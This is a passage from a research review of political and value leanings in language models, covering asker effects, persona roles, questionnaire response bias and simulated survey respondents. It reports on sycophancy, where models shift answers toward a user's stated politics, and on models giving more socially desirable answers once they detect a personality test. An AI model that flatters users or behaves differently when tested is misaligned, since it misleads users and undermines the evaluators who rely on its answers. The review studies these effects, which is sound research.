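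The measure itself adds to the imbalance. Törnberg and Schimmel count a leftward move as a smaller Wasserstein distance from Democrats, and a rightward move as a smaller distance from Republicans. Take the invented question used earlier to explain that distance, where the options run from A (the most liberal) to D and the shares are 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent for Democrats and 10, 20, 30 and 40 for Republicans. A model can start at B and move one step either way:

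| Model's answer | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Moving left from B to A brings the model no closer to the Democrats, so the measure records no leftward movement, while moving right from B to C brings it 0.13 closer to the Republicans. The real data show signs of the same problem. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs of the experiment, the progressive asker's effect on the distance from Democrats was zero, so the ratio of eight has no stable meaning. Yet in the original run, the progressive asker had raised the share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats by 10 to 17 points. The models seem to have moved left, but often past the typical Democrat instead of towards them.

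Törnberg and Schimmel also take it as a sign of accommodation that the models leaning furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80 across the six models). But movement is the end position minus the starting position, so the starting position is part of both quantities they correlate. If three models started at −1.2, −0.8 and −0.4 and the conservative introduction took them all to 0.5, they would move 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9 points. Starting position and movement would then be perfectly correlated, whether the models were flattering the asker or obeying an instruction.

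A high correlation would appear even if the end positions were random. If the starting and end positions are unrelated and both have variance V, the covariance between leaning left at the start and moving right is V, and the variance of the movement is 2V. The expected correlation is V divided by the square root of V × 2V, or about 0.71. Six models are far too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.71.

Models predict that the asker wants a Democratic answer, but this finding doesn't show whether that prediction shapes their own answers or the reverse. A model that treats the liberal answer as correct may simply report that the asker wants the correct answer. The models also placed the unnamed asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

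Törnberg and Schimmel tested this more directly by replacing the imagined researcher with somebody else, in a small follow-up with the 30 most partisan questions. They introduced the asker as a student doing civics homework, an ordinary American answering a survey, or a retiree who had received a survey in the mail. The models' average distance from Democrats changed by −0.008, 0.035 and 0.032, compared with 0.469 when the asker was the conservative Republican. If the default leaning were mostly an adjustment to a liberal academic, it should have shrunk far more when the asker was a retiree. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since its distance rose from 0.172 to 0.315 when the asker was an ordinary American.

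Debevc and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Some of their introductions reminded the model that it was taking a political test, which should make it more likely to treat the asker as a researcher. Most runs moved slightly towards the centre rather than further left. Sycophancy therefore explains why users who say they are conservative get different answers, but there is little evidence that it causes the leaning other users see.

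### Giving the model a political role

A persona prompt can specify a political position as well as a country. Debevc and colleagues told their models to answer as supporters of each corner of the political compass, and the larger ones mostly did. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −2.73 by default, −7.42 when answering as a Marxist and 6.94 when answering as a believer in laissez-faire. Assigning a role can therefore move a score ten times as much as changing the language does.

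The centrist role, by contrast, made Gemma 3 27B's answers milder but changed their political direction much less. The model gave a "strongly" answer to 61 per cent of the economic statements by default, but to only 21 per cent as a centrist. The share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71 to 64 per cent, and the share of its social answers that pointed in the libertarian direction hardly changed. A developer who tells a chatbot to be centrist may therefore get a more moderate tone without more balanced positions.

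The models were also poor at playing left-wing authoritarians. Excluding the smallest model, about 74 per cent of their economic answers moved left as instructed, but only 48 per cent of their social answers moved in the authoritarian direction, which is no better than chance. They almost never refused to answer, and the larger models did give mostly authoritarian answers when told to play right-wing authoritarians. The PCT may partly explain this, because many of its authoritarian statements are about religion and sex, and a left-wing authoritarian could reasonably reject those.

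### Judging, advising and acting

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) changed the model's role but not its politics. Its benchmark has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Half set obedience against what the researchers call emancipative values (autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice). The other half set respect for the sacred against secular attitudes such as scepticism. These contrasts are versions of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

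In a quarter of the scenarios, the model judges what somebody else has done. In the others, it advises a person, chooses on a person's behalf, or acts as an agent that carries out a task itself. Twenty models from American, Chinese, French and Russian companies answered every scenario at least 30 times, with the randomness turned down to zero. The table shows how often they chose the emancipative or secular option:

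| The model's role | Share of emancipative or secular choices |
|---|---|
| Judging another's behaviour | 0.80 |
| Advising | 0.67 |
| Choosing on a person's behalf | 0.62 |
| Acting as an agent | 0.57 |

The models were thus most liberal when nothing depended on their answer and least liberal when they had to act. Barmettler found something similar in Switzerland, where models sided with the left on a questionnaire but with the centre when voting on actual laws. Caution could explain both results, since defying a convention on a user's behalf is riskier than commenting on it.

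Some models changed far more than others between roles. On the emancipative scenarios, DeepSeek V3.2's share varied by only 0.07, while the share for GigaChat 2 Max, a Russian model, varied by 0.46. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed within 0.12 on both axes.

Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's W to test whether the ranking of the models persisted across the four roles. W equals 1 if the models rank in the same order in every role, and averages 0.25 if the four rankings are unrelated. It was 0.74 on the emancipative axis and 0.51 on the secular one, both well above chance. These values correspond to average correlations of 0.65 and 0.35 between the rankings in any two roles. Because each role had its own scenarios, even perfectly steady models would not have reached 1. The researchers estimate that they would have reached about 0.80 and 0.56.

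The ranking was stable mostly at its two ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, and GPT-5 was always in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. In the middle, the Russian model T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th.

The benchmark has serious flaws. The order of the two options never changed, and where the researchers could classify the options automatically, the emancipative or secular one came second 91.5 per cent of the time. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore look liberal in every role. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers have no record of how many scenarios or which models it covered. The emancipative or secular option also tended to be slightly longer and more hedged.

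This habit is less likely to explain the drop from 0.80 to 0.57, unless it varies with the role. The different scenarios are a more serious problem for that comparison. Although the researchers balanced the themes across roles, approving of an unconventional choice in one story tests something different from making an unconventional choice in another.

The researchers also did not give the scenarios to people, so the benchmark can compare models and roles with one another but can't show that any of them is to the left of the public. A share of 0.57 is above the midpoint of a test whose scenarios Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and three experts screened, but that midpoint is not a measure of public opinion. If most people would choose the emancipative option 70 per cent of the time, a model at 0.57 would be more conventional than they are.

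### Which kinds of persistence hold

The direction of the progressive leaning survives most of these changes, but its size survives few of them:

| Change | Direction | Size | Ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | Holds overall, though single answers flip | Changes for some models | Not reported |
| One side's vocabulary or premises | Reverses on some questions | Changes clearly | Not reported |
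| Language and format of the PCT | Holds on average in larger models | Often changes by 0.5 to 0.8 points | Not reported |
| Asker with no stated politics | Holds | Changes little on average | Unstable, on 30 questions |
| Progressive asker | Holds | Grows | Models become more alike |
| Conservative asker | Reverses | Changes most | Unstable |
| Centrist role | Holds | Shrinks | Mostly holds |
| Judging, advising or acting | Holds on average, relative to the test's midpoint | Smallest when acting | Holds at the ends only |

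How models rank against each other has had the least attention, but Törnberg and Schimmel's figures for the 30 most partisan questions allow a rough check. With no introduction, GPT-5 was the closest of the six models to Democrats and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the furthest away. With the conservative asker, GPT-5 became the furthest away and Gemini the second closest. Even with the retiree, GPT-5 moved from closest to fourth closest, although the gaps between models were small. A user can't identify the least partisan chatbot from default scores alone, because the model that looks most moderate to a researcher may not be the one that changes least between users.

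## Whether the questionnaires measure values at all

Psychologists want a test to be both reliable and valid. Ye and colleagues explain that a reliable test gives the same result when repeated, and a valid test measures what it is meant to measure. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too high are reliable but not valid. A questionnaire that works well on people may fail on models, because models can have habits of answering that people don't share.

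### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items

Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I help others", raises a respondent's helpfulness score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I rarely help others", lowers it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researcher subtracts each answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6, so that a higher number always indicates greater helpfulness.

The table shows three invented respondents. The last column is the average of the two original answers minus the midpoint, 3:

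| Respondent | "I help others" | "I rarely help others" | Score, forward item only | Score, reversed item only | Score, both | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Follows the content | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Disagrees with both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

A model that answers 4 to both a forward item and a reversed one looks prosocial on the first and unhelpful on the second. Scoring both puts it at the midpoint, which is the right result for a model whose answers don't depend on the item's content. A questionnaire with only forward items can't distinguish this model from a helpful one.

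### An audit of 56 models

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 post-trained models 29 scales and tasks that large groups of people had already completed. Five of the scales came from a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with answers from 20,993 people for comparison. The other 24 scales and tasks measured willingness to take risks. None measured political opinions, moral foundations or Schwartz's values. The only trait measured that is close to a prosocial leaning is agreeableness, which covers traits such as kindness and cooperation.

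The method compares each respondent's average answer to the forward items with their average answer to the reversed ones, before any recoding. Call the respondent's true level of the trait *t*, their response bias *b* and the midpoint *m*. The forward average is then *t* + *b*, and the reversed average is 2*m* − *t* + *b*. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, so their correlation, *r*, is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Ignoring random noise, bias accounts for a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the differences.

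For agreeableness, the correlation was −0.69 among people and +0.61 among models, so bias accounted for about 16 per cent of the differences between people but 81 per cent of those between models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of those between models. The correlations among models stayed positive when the researchers excluded five models that gave the same number to every item, and also when they dropped reversed items containing a negation, which models often misread.

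Some models were biased towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so sycophancy, which should make models agree too much, doesn't explain the biases well. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and chance could explain the difference. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, had about half the average bias of the open-weight ones. On agreeableness, the proprietary models' typical bias was no larger than a typical person's.

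Response bias can also make a poor test look reliable. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On scales with equal numbers of reversed and non-reversed items, the correlation was close to zero. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable within a questionnaire, so getting the same score ten times doesn't show that the score reflects a value.

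The figure of 81 to 90 per cent describes differences between models, so it doesn't measure a leaning that they all share. If every model had a true agreeableness of 4.5 and they varied only in how readily they agreed with statements, bias would explain all of the variation even though every model was highly agreeable. The audit therefore casts more doubt on rankings of models than on a shared leaning. It does provide some evidence against a strong shared leaning, since the models clustered near the midpoint of each trait once the researchers had separated out the bias. But half of the open-weight models have at most 7.5 billion parameters, and small models that answer almost at random would also land near the midpoint.

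### How large is the habit of agreeing?

Some of the agreement bias reported in the literature comes from researchers' mistakes. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) corrected an error in their earlier audit, in which models answered a workplace survey in the role of 100 real Lithuanian employees. The audit had reported that GPT-5.4 mini agreed more than people did by 1.29 standard deviations of the human scores, but the corrected figure is 0.21.

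The human data file contained recoded answers to reverse-scored items, while the model data file contained the raw answers. On the item "I usually resist new ideas", people averaged 1.86 out of 5, which the human file stored as 4.14, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.97. The raw averages were nearly the same, but the comparison showed a gap of more than two points.

The earlier index of agreement was also wrong. It subtracted the average answer on reversed items from the average on forward items, which gives zero for someone who agrees with everything and a high value for someone who answers according to the content. The new index averages the two instead, as in the last column of the table above.

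Even with the correction, models answer differently from people. The median agreement shift across 47 text-generating models was also only 0.21, but only because two larger differences nearly cancel out. The models typically agreed less than people with forward items and more than people with reversed ones. Their answers to the two kinds of item differed by 1.20 points, compared with 2.00 for people, so they distinguished less sharply between a statement and its opposite. The correction doesn't overturn Meyer and colleagues' result, because their test uses the original answers to both kinds of item. Models can have little agreement bias on average and still differ from one another mainly in how much of it they have.

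In other settings, models say "no" too often. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Rewording the English questions to require a yes or no answer increased negative answers in all five models, by 31 to 203 per cent. When Braun asked whether they disagreed that a clause was valid, four of the five still leaned towards "no", although "no" now meant that the clause was valid. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern. These questions have correct answers and aren't about values, but the results show that researchers can't correct for response bias by assuming that models agree too much.

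Under some prompts, models answer value questionnaires in a coherent, human-like way. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* gave six models all 57 items of Schwartz's revised questionnaire in a single conversation, 300 times for each kind of prompt. With the standard instructions, the answers didn't resemble those of a human population. The researchers then added a "value anchor", which told the model to answer as a person who cares about, for example, obeying rules or protecting the environment. With the anchor, the models ranked the 19 values in much the same order as 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, and much the same values went together.

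Pure response bias couldn't produce this structure, so the questionnaire can measure more than a tendency to agree. However, each prompt gave the model a value to start from. The result shows that models have learned how human values relate to each other, but it doesn't show which values they express when the prompt doesn't supply one.

### Answers that make a good impression

Reversed items don't detect socially desirable responding, the tendency to give the most flattering answer. A model that always does this will choose 5 for "I help others" and 1 for "I rarely help others". Once the second item is reverse-scored, the model gets 5 on both and appears to have no response bias, just like a respondent who really is helpful.

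Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can shift their answers to make a good impression. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 60 personality statements as each of 50 invented people, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. On an ordinary seven-point scale, every model's answers shifted significantly in the desirable direction on all five traits.

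The researchers then put the same statements into 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair described different traits, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated them almost equally flattering. An invented example is "I comfort people who are upset" paired with "I finish what I start". The model had to indicate which statement was more accurate, so it couldn't endorse every flattering statement. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant, but the scores also reflected the invented people's assigned traits somewhat less closely.

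The experiment shows how models answer when a prompt asks them to impress, but not how much they try to impress by default. As evidence of the default behaviour, Okada and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salecha and others, in which models gave more desirable answers once they could tell they were taking a personality test. The benevolence bias that Li and colleagues measured, a tendency towards kinder and more approved answers, also appeared without an instruction to impress.

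A person's flattering self-description is misleading if they act differently. Researchers can check for the same mismatch in a model by comparing its questionnaire answers with what it chooses and writes.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 5,144 situations from four existing collections, covering everyday dilemmas, moral choices, social problems and the use of AI. It tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Twenty were post-trained for instructions or chat, and 15 were base models.

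For each situation, the model rated several ready-made responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote its own response. It later chose between that response and the ready-made ones. Separately, it answered a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

Ratings predicted choices fairly well. The researchers scored a choice as 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the lower-rated one and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They then subtracted 0.5, the result expected by chance. Across the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the median was 0.228, equivalent to choosing the higher-rated response about 73 per cent of the time. Ten of the 17 met all the researchers' criteria for consistency across the four collections.

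The researchers also turned each kind of answer into a ranking of Schwartz's ten values and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

Chetvergov and colleagues could compare the questionnaire's ranking with the values in what the models wrote for only 14 configurations, and the two were almost unrelated. A model could change its emphasis even within one situation. GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response offering support and financial advice, preferred a different response in every paired comparison, and then wrote an answer about legal options, safety and regaining control.

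Part of the mismatch arises because values are hard to identify in free text. The researchers used other language models for this, and the results depended heavily on which one they chose. Their main method found no value in almost half of the answers, while another found several in nearly every answer. Errors like these lower the correlations even if a model's priorities are steady. The questionnaire also describes people in general terms, while the free answers deal with particular problems. No configuration had enough usable labels in all four collections to meet the researchers' standard for comparing value profiles. The figure of 0.04 is therefore weak evidence that questionnaires and free text are unrelated, but it does not support predicting one from the other.

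The broad priorities were more consistent than the full rankings. Benevolence ranked in the top two in both the ratings and the free answers, and power ranked last in both the choices and the free answers. This fits a general prosocial leaning, although self-direction and conformity ranked highest in the choices.

In all 18 configurations with enough data to test it, swapping the order of the two options in a forced choice changed how often the model chose each one. Ten configurations favoured the option labelled A and eight favoured B. A forced choice is therefore informative only if the researcher presents both orders, which GYROval, for example, did not do.

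### Which findings are exposed

Agree–disagree tests are the most exposed to response bias, but not all of their left-wing results depend on it. In Debevc and colleagues' figures, always answering "strongly disagree" on the PCT shifts the social score but not the economic one. A habit of giving the same answer could therefore distort a model's libertarian social score much more easily than its economic score.

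Löhr and colleagues scored the answers so that a tendency to agree with statements would cancel out, and all eight of their models still scored on the left. Response bias can explain very little of the most extreme economic score, −0.917 on a scale that ends at −1, because a model can get that score only by accepting nearly every left-wing statement and rejecting nearly every right-wing one.

Rankings on these tests are less secure. Sakhawat and colleagues found that results were stable between runs, but this doesn't show that the rankings reflect values, because a stable habit of answering would produce the same result. Two models a point apart on the PCT may differ in how they use the answer scale rather than in their politics.

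Response biases have less effect on comparisons with human populations when those comparisons use the pattern of answers across many questions. Haslett and colleagues, for example, adjusted for each respondent's average rating, which removes any constant tendency to give high or low ratings. Such a tendency couldn't explain Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's results either, because the models they tested rated some actions as more justifiable than people did and others as less justifiable.

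The human data that models are compared with can also contain response bias. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts World Values Survey respondents into five types as a benchmark for models. One type, with 24.4 per cent of respondents, scores low on all ten of Schwartz's values. These people may care less about all of these values, or they may just avoid the top of the scale.

A habit of agreeing can't affect a choice between two named policies or candidates, because there is no "agree" option, but the order of the options can. A habit of saying "no" can affect votes for or against a motion. It can't explain Chen and colleagues' results on party labels, though, because it is present in both the labelled and the unlabelled votes and cancels out when the two are compared.

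Self-descriptions such as "I help others" are the weakest evidence of prosocial leanings. Choices in economic games are less affected by a model's tendency to agree with statements, because they don't present any.

Social desirability is harder to rule out. If the liberal answer also sounds the most decent, a model that gives decent-sounding answers will appear liberal on balanced questionnaires, adjusted ratings and forced choices. Okada and colleagues' solution would require pairs of left-wing and right-wing positions that sound equally respectable, but liberal and conservative raters would probably disagree about which pairs qualify.

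## Models standing in for survey respondents

With most of the questionnaires so far, researchers asked a model for its own answer or a typical citizen's. Simulating individual respondents is a more exact test. Researchers give the model the age, sex, country and other traits of a real survey respondent, tell it to answer as that person, and compare the two sets of answers. If the simulated people are on average more progressive or more prosocial than the real ones, the leaning persists even when the model is told to answer as someone else.

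The answer also matters outside research because companies sell simulated respondents as a cheap substitute for interviews, and a model's leanings could skew estimates of public opinion.

### Fourteen thousand Europeans

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from participants in Round 11 of the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each respondent by country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and the participant's own ratings of 21 values, such as being rich, following traditions and treating people equally. The descriptions didn't mention a party or a position on the left–right scale.

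Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions in the role of each person. Every question went into a separate conversation, so the models couldn't adjust an answer to fit an earlier one. All the prompts were in English.

The researchers report each gap in standard deviations of the human answers. They subtract the average human answer from the average simulated one and divide by the spread of the human answers, which makes a four-option question comparable with a scale from 0 to 10. If answers followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.5 would put the average simulated person above about 69 per cent of real people. The table shows 12 of the 15 questions:

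| Attitude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly try to be helpful | +0.51 | +1.02 |
| People mostly try to be fair | +0.17 | +1.06 |
| Most people can be trusted | −0.56 | +0.49 |
| Government should reduce income differences | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Worry about climate change | +0.43 | +0.14 |
| Personal responsibility to reduce climate change | +0.66 | +0.54 |
| Admit immigrants of a different ethnic group | +0.19 | +0.56 |
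| Immigrants make the country a better place | −0.27 | +0.73 |
| Children should learn obedience | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| The country needs loyalty to its leaders | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| How religious the person is | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Interest in politics | +0.79 | +0.64 |

In both models, the simulated respondents were more progressive on redistribution, climate change and obedience than the real people they were based on. The fixed order of the answer options and a tendency to agree can't explain the results on both redistribution and obedience. Those two questions used the same five options, but the answers moved towards agreement on one and away from it on the other.

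The models' answers conflicted on trust and on immigrants' effect on a country. Gemini's simulated respondents were more willing than the real respondents to admit immigrants, but rated immigrants' effect on the country slightly worse. A single liberal leaning behind all the answers would not easily explain this combination.

The evidence on prosocial leanings is indirect, because someone can believe that strangers are fair and helpful without helping anyone.

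One of the larger gaps is in political interest, which leans neither left nor right. A third of the real respondents said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80 per cent of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. But an interest in politics makes a good impression, as do most of the other answers that the models gave too often. Suchecki and Florès note that this pattern fits earlier evidence that models give socially desirable answers, but they offer this as context, not as a proven cause.

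These averages don't describe Europe as a whole, because the sample includes 500 people from each country regardless of population. The comparison between the real and simulated groups is still sound, since both consist of the same people.

### Reading too much into stated values

Some of the progressive shift may come from the descriptions. Suchecki and Florès estimated how much each trait contributed to the predictable part of the answers. In answers about support for redistribution, a person's rating of equal treatment contributed 14 per cent among real people, but 48 per cent in Gemini and 67 per cent in GPT-5-mini. Among real people, the country they lived in contributed most (36 per cent). In answers about personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature contributed 25 per cent among real people, but 54 per cent in Gemini and 62 per cent in GPT-5-mini.

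The models thus answered as if anyone who values equal treatment must want the government to narrow income differences, but many real people who value equal treatment oppose this. Survey respondents tend to say that they care about equality and nature. If most do, a model that takes these statements too literally will make the whole sample look more progressive, even if the model has no leaning of its own. Comparing simulated averages with and without the 21 value ratings would help to distinguish the effect of this literal reading from the model's own leaning.

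Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, described people to six models only by age, sex, education, social class and country, not by their values. The models took the role of people from Argentina, Britain, China and the United States and answered 15 World Values Survey questions about living standards, the economy and democracy. In 94.4 per cent of the 90 comparisons, the difference between a model's average and the human average was statistically significant. With samples this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the figure is weaker evidence against the models than it looks.

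In their second test, which is easier to interpret, they drew real respondents at random and checked whether the sample's average was closer to the full survey's than the model's was. One respondent came closer 47.5 per cent of the time, two respondents 60.8 per cent and 128 respondents 97.6 per cent. On these questions, the model was about as close to the full survey's average as one or two randomly chosen respondents were.

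Ivetta and colleagues describe the models' biases as unpredictable and cite a 2024 study by Boelaert and others in which the direction of the errors varied from topic to topic. This is a serious objection to treating every shifted average as part of one progressive leaning. In the European survey, the two models agreed in direction on 12 of the 15 questions, but this only partly answers the objection because it is evidence from only two models.

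### A shifted average and lost variety

A simulation can put people in the right order and still get the average wrong. Take four invented people who rate their support for a policy from 0 to 10, and three simulations of them:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Shifted | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Squeezed | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Shifted and squeezed | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

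All three simulations correlate perfectly with the real answers. If each simulated answer equals *a* + *b* times the real one, the correlation is exactly 1 for any *a* and any positive *b*, so shifting or squeezing all the answers doesn't change the correlation. A leaning is a shift in the average, so a high correlation with real people's answers is not evidence against a leaning.

Actual simulations also get the order wrong. In Suchecki and Florès' study, the simulated people's answers correlated with those of the real people they copied at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. No method could predict the answers perfectly from the descriptions, because two people with the same description often disagree. The researchers' own statistical model, which predicted answers from the same traits, explained 19.2 per cent of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44.

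The simulated answers lost variety in a particular way. The next table splits the variation into the part that the description predicts and the part that it doesn't, with the total variation among real people set to 1:

| | Predicted by the description | Not predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

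The simulated answers differed more between types of people than real answers did, while most of the variation among people of the same type disappeared. On whether children should learn obedience, the simulated answers varied more between types than real people's answers varied in total. Asking again did not restore the lost variation. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as the same 1,000 people, its answers varied between runs by only 12 per cent of the human variation that the descriptions leave unexplained.

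A loss of variety in the answers can by itself shift the average. If 60 per cent of a group support redistribution and every simulated member gives the group's most common answer, support looks unanimous and the group looks further left than it is. But this can't explain all of the models' errors. Both models answered "quite interested" in politics most of the time, though that was not the most common answer among the real people.

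### Altruism and trust in 74 countries

The Global Preference Survey has more direct questions about prosocial attitudes. It measures altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favours), negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment), patience and willingness to take risks. The altruism questions cover how willing people are to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected sum they would donate. Respondents only state their willingness to give and don't divide money with another player, as they would in an economic game.

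*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* describes a simulation of a survey, covering about 70,000 of the original respondents in 74 countries. The models were given each person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated ability, but not their values. They answered in the local language, with sums of money adapted to the country. Seven models produced eight runs because GPT-4o mini also answered everything in English.

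Within countries, people who were more altruistic in the real survey tended to be more altruistic in the simulation too. The correlation between real and simulated answers was positive in 92.5 per cent of run-country combinations for altruism, 83.3 per cent for positive reciprocity and 50.7 per cent for trust, the last no better than chance. Even the positive correlations were weak, and controlling for age, gender and ability removed most of the match.

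The result for trust seems to come from a mistaken association between mathematical ability and lower trust. In the real survey, people who rate their own mathematical ability highly are slightly more trusting. In four of the eight runs, including those with GPT-4o and both Gemini models, simulated people who were good at mathematics were clearly less trusting. These were also the four runs in which simulated trust moved in the opposite direction to real trust in most countries. The language of the prompt also mattered. GPT-4o mini had the right sign for trust in 84 per cent of countries when it answered in local languages, but in only 36 per cent when it answered in English.

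Women are slightly more altruistic than men in the human data, and all eight model runs exaggerated this gap, by between 0.06 and 0.45 standard deviations. The simulated answers also varied much less than the real ones. For altruism, they had only about a tenth as many distinct values, although the real survey's method of filling in missing answers inflates the human count. For trust, which was measured with a single question, even the most varied run used only about 7 of the 11 options in a typical country.

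This loss is considerable because preferences in the original survey differed even more between individuals than between countries, as *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences* reports. The simulation did no better on countries. Of 35 published country-level relationships, such as the one between patience and national income, GPT-4o reproduced 13 and GPT-4o mini, in local languages, reproduced only one.

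These figures don't show whether the simulated people were more generous on average than the real ones, because shifting every simulated person's altruism by the same amount would leave the figures unchanged. The simulation is good evidence that models can roughly predict who tends to be altruistic, but it doesn't show whether they have a prosocial leaning.

### What makes a family ideal

Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, in *AI as Respondent*, used a factorial survey to study what simulated people value in others. In this kind of survey, respondents rate short descriptions of invented families. Features such as income and communication vary independently, so researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a family's rating. The human ratings came from 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and both an English and a Chinese version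 of DeepSeek rate the families as people with those respondents' traits.

Models and people agreed on the direction and order of the effects. Both gave higher ratings to families that communicated well, had the community's respect and earned more. But the models put too much weight on harmony and respect, as if these were signs of moral worth. The models' ratings also varied less, with variances of 1.1 to 2.1 compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people.

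The extra weight on harmony may reflect a prosocial leaning that isn't progressive. A traditionalist would also want a family to get on well and have the neighbours' respect, and might care about both more than a liberal would. The extra weight appeared with models from both American and Chinese companies, though five setups are too few to say much about either country.

### Does a lookup table do better?

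Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated respondents with a much simpler method, a lookup table that finds real people with the same traits and returns their most common answer. They built the table from half of each survey's respondents and tested it on people from the other half. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answered 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries.

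On the American questions, the lookup table predicted a person's exact answer 58.9 per cent of the time, which was also the best result from any model. Llama 3.1 8B managed about 50 per cent. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8 per cent right, while the models got between 17.0 and 24.9 per cent when they gave a single answer. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the conclusion.

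The models again exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' answers on whether men should go out to work while women look after the home, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explained 1.5 per cent of the variation in real answers and up to 67 per cent in simulated ones. More capable models were no better, and Sonnet generally exaggerated more than Haiku.

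These American descriptions included the person's political views and party. When told that somebody is conservative, a model seems to exaggerate the contrast with liberals, which a fixed progressive leaning would hardly produce. The European descriptions left the model to infer the person's politics, which may be why a shift to the left could appear there. The benchmark can't settle this because it measures accuracy and group differences, not whether the errors lean left.

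Its results also seem to conflict with those of Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, whose simulated groups differed too little and showed none of the differences they found between real women's and men's ratings. The type of question could explain this. In the family experiment, the model had a detailed description of a family to respond to, so the respondent's traits may have had less influence than on a bare question about banks, where the model has little other information.

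### Asking for the spread directly

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that part of the problem is how researchers question the models. Many studies ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat the spread of its answers as the spread of opinion in a population. A model tends to repeat itself, so the simulated population looks nearly unanimous. The alternative is to ask the model what share of people would choose each option, or to ask for the average and standard deviation and calculate the shares from those.

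They tested these methods on 144 short moral scenarios, which 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and on 36 questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme in 32 countries. On the family questions, repeated asking matched the real distributions worst for both models tested, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. A blend of the two direct methods matched best in 21 countries for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Llama. Direct questions usually matched better on the moral scenarios too, but not for every model. GPT-3.5 did badly when asked for shares, and Qwen 3 32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

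The benchmark by Chen, Zhu and Zheng supports the reply. The models it tested came much closer to the real distribution of answers when they estimated a probability for each option than when they gave a single answer. But they still predicted individuals' answers poorly. On the World Values Survey questions, the option a model rated most probable was the person's real answer at most 28 per cent of the time.

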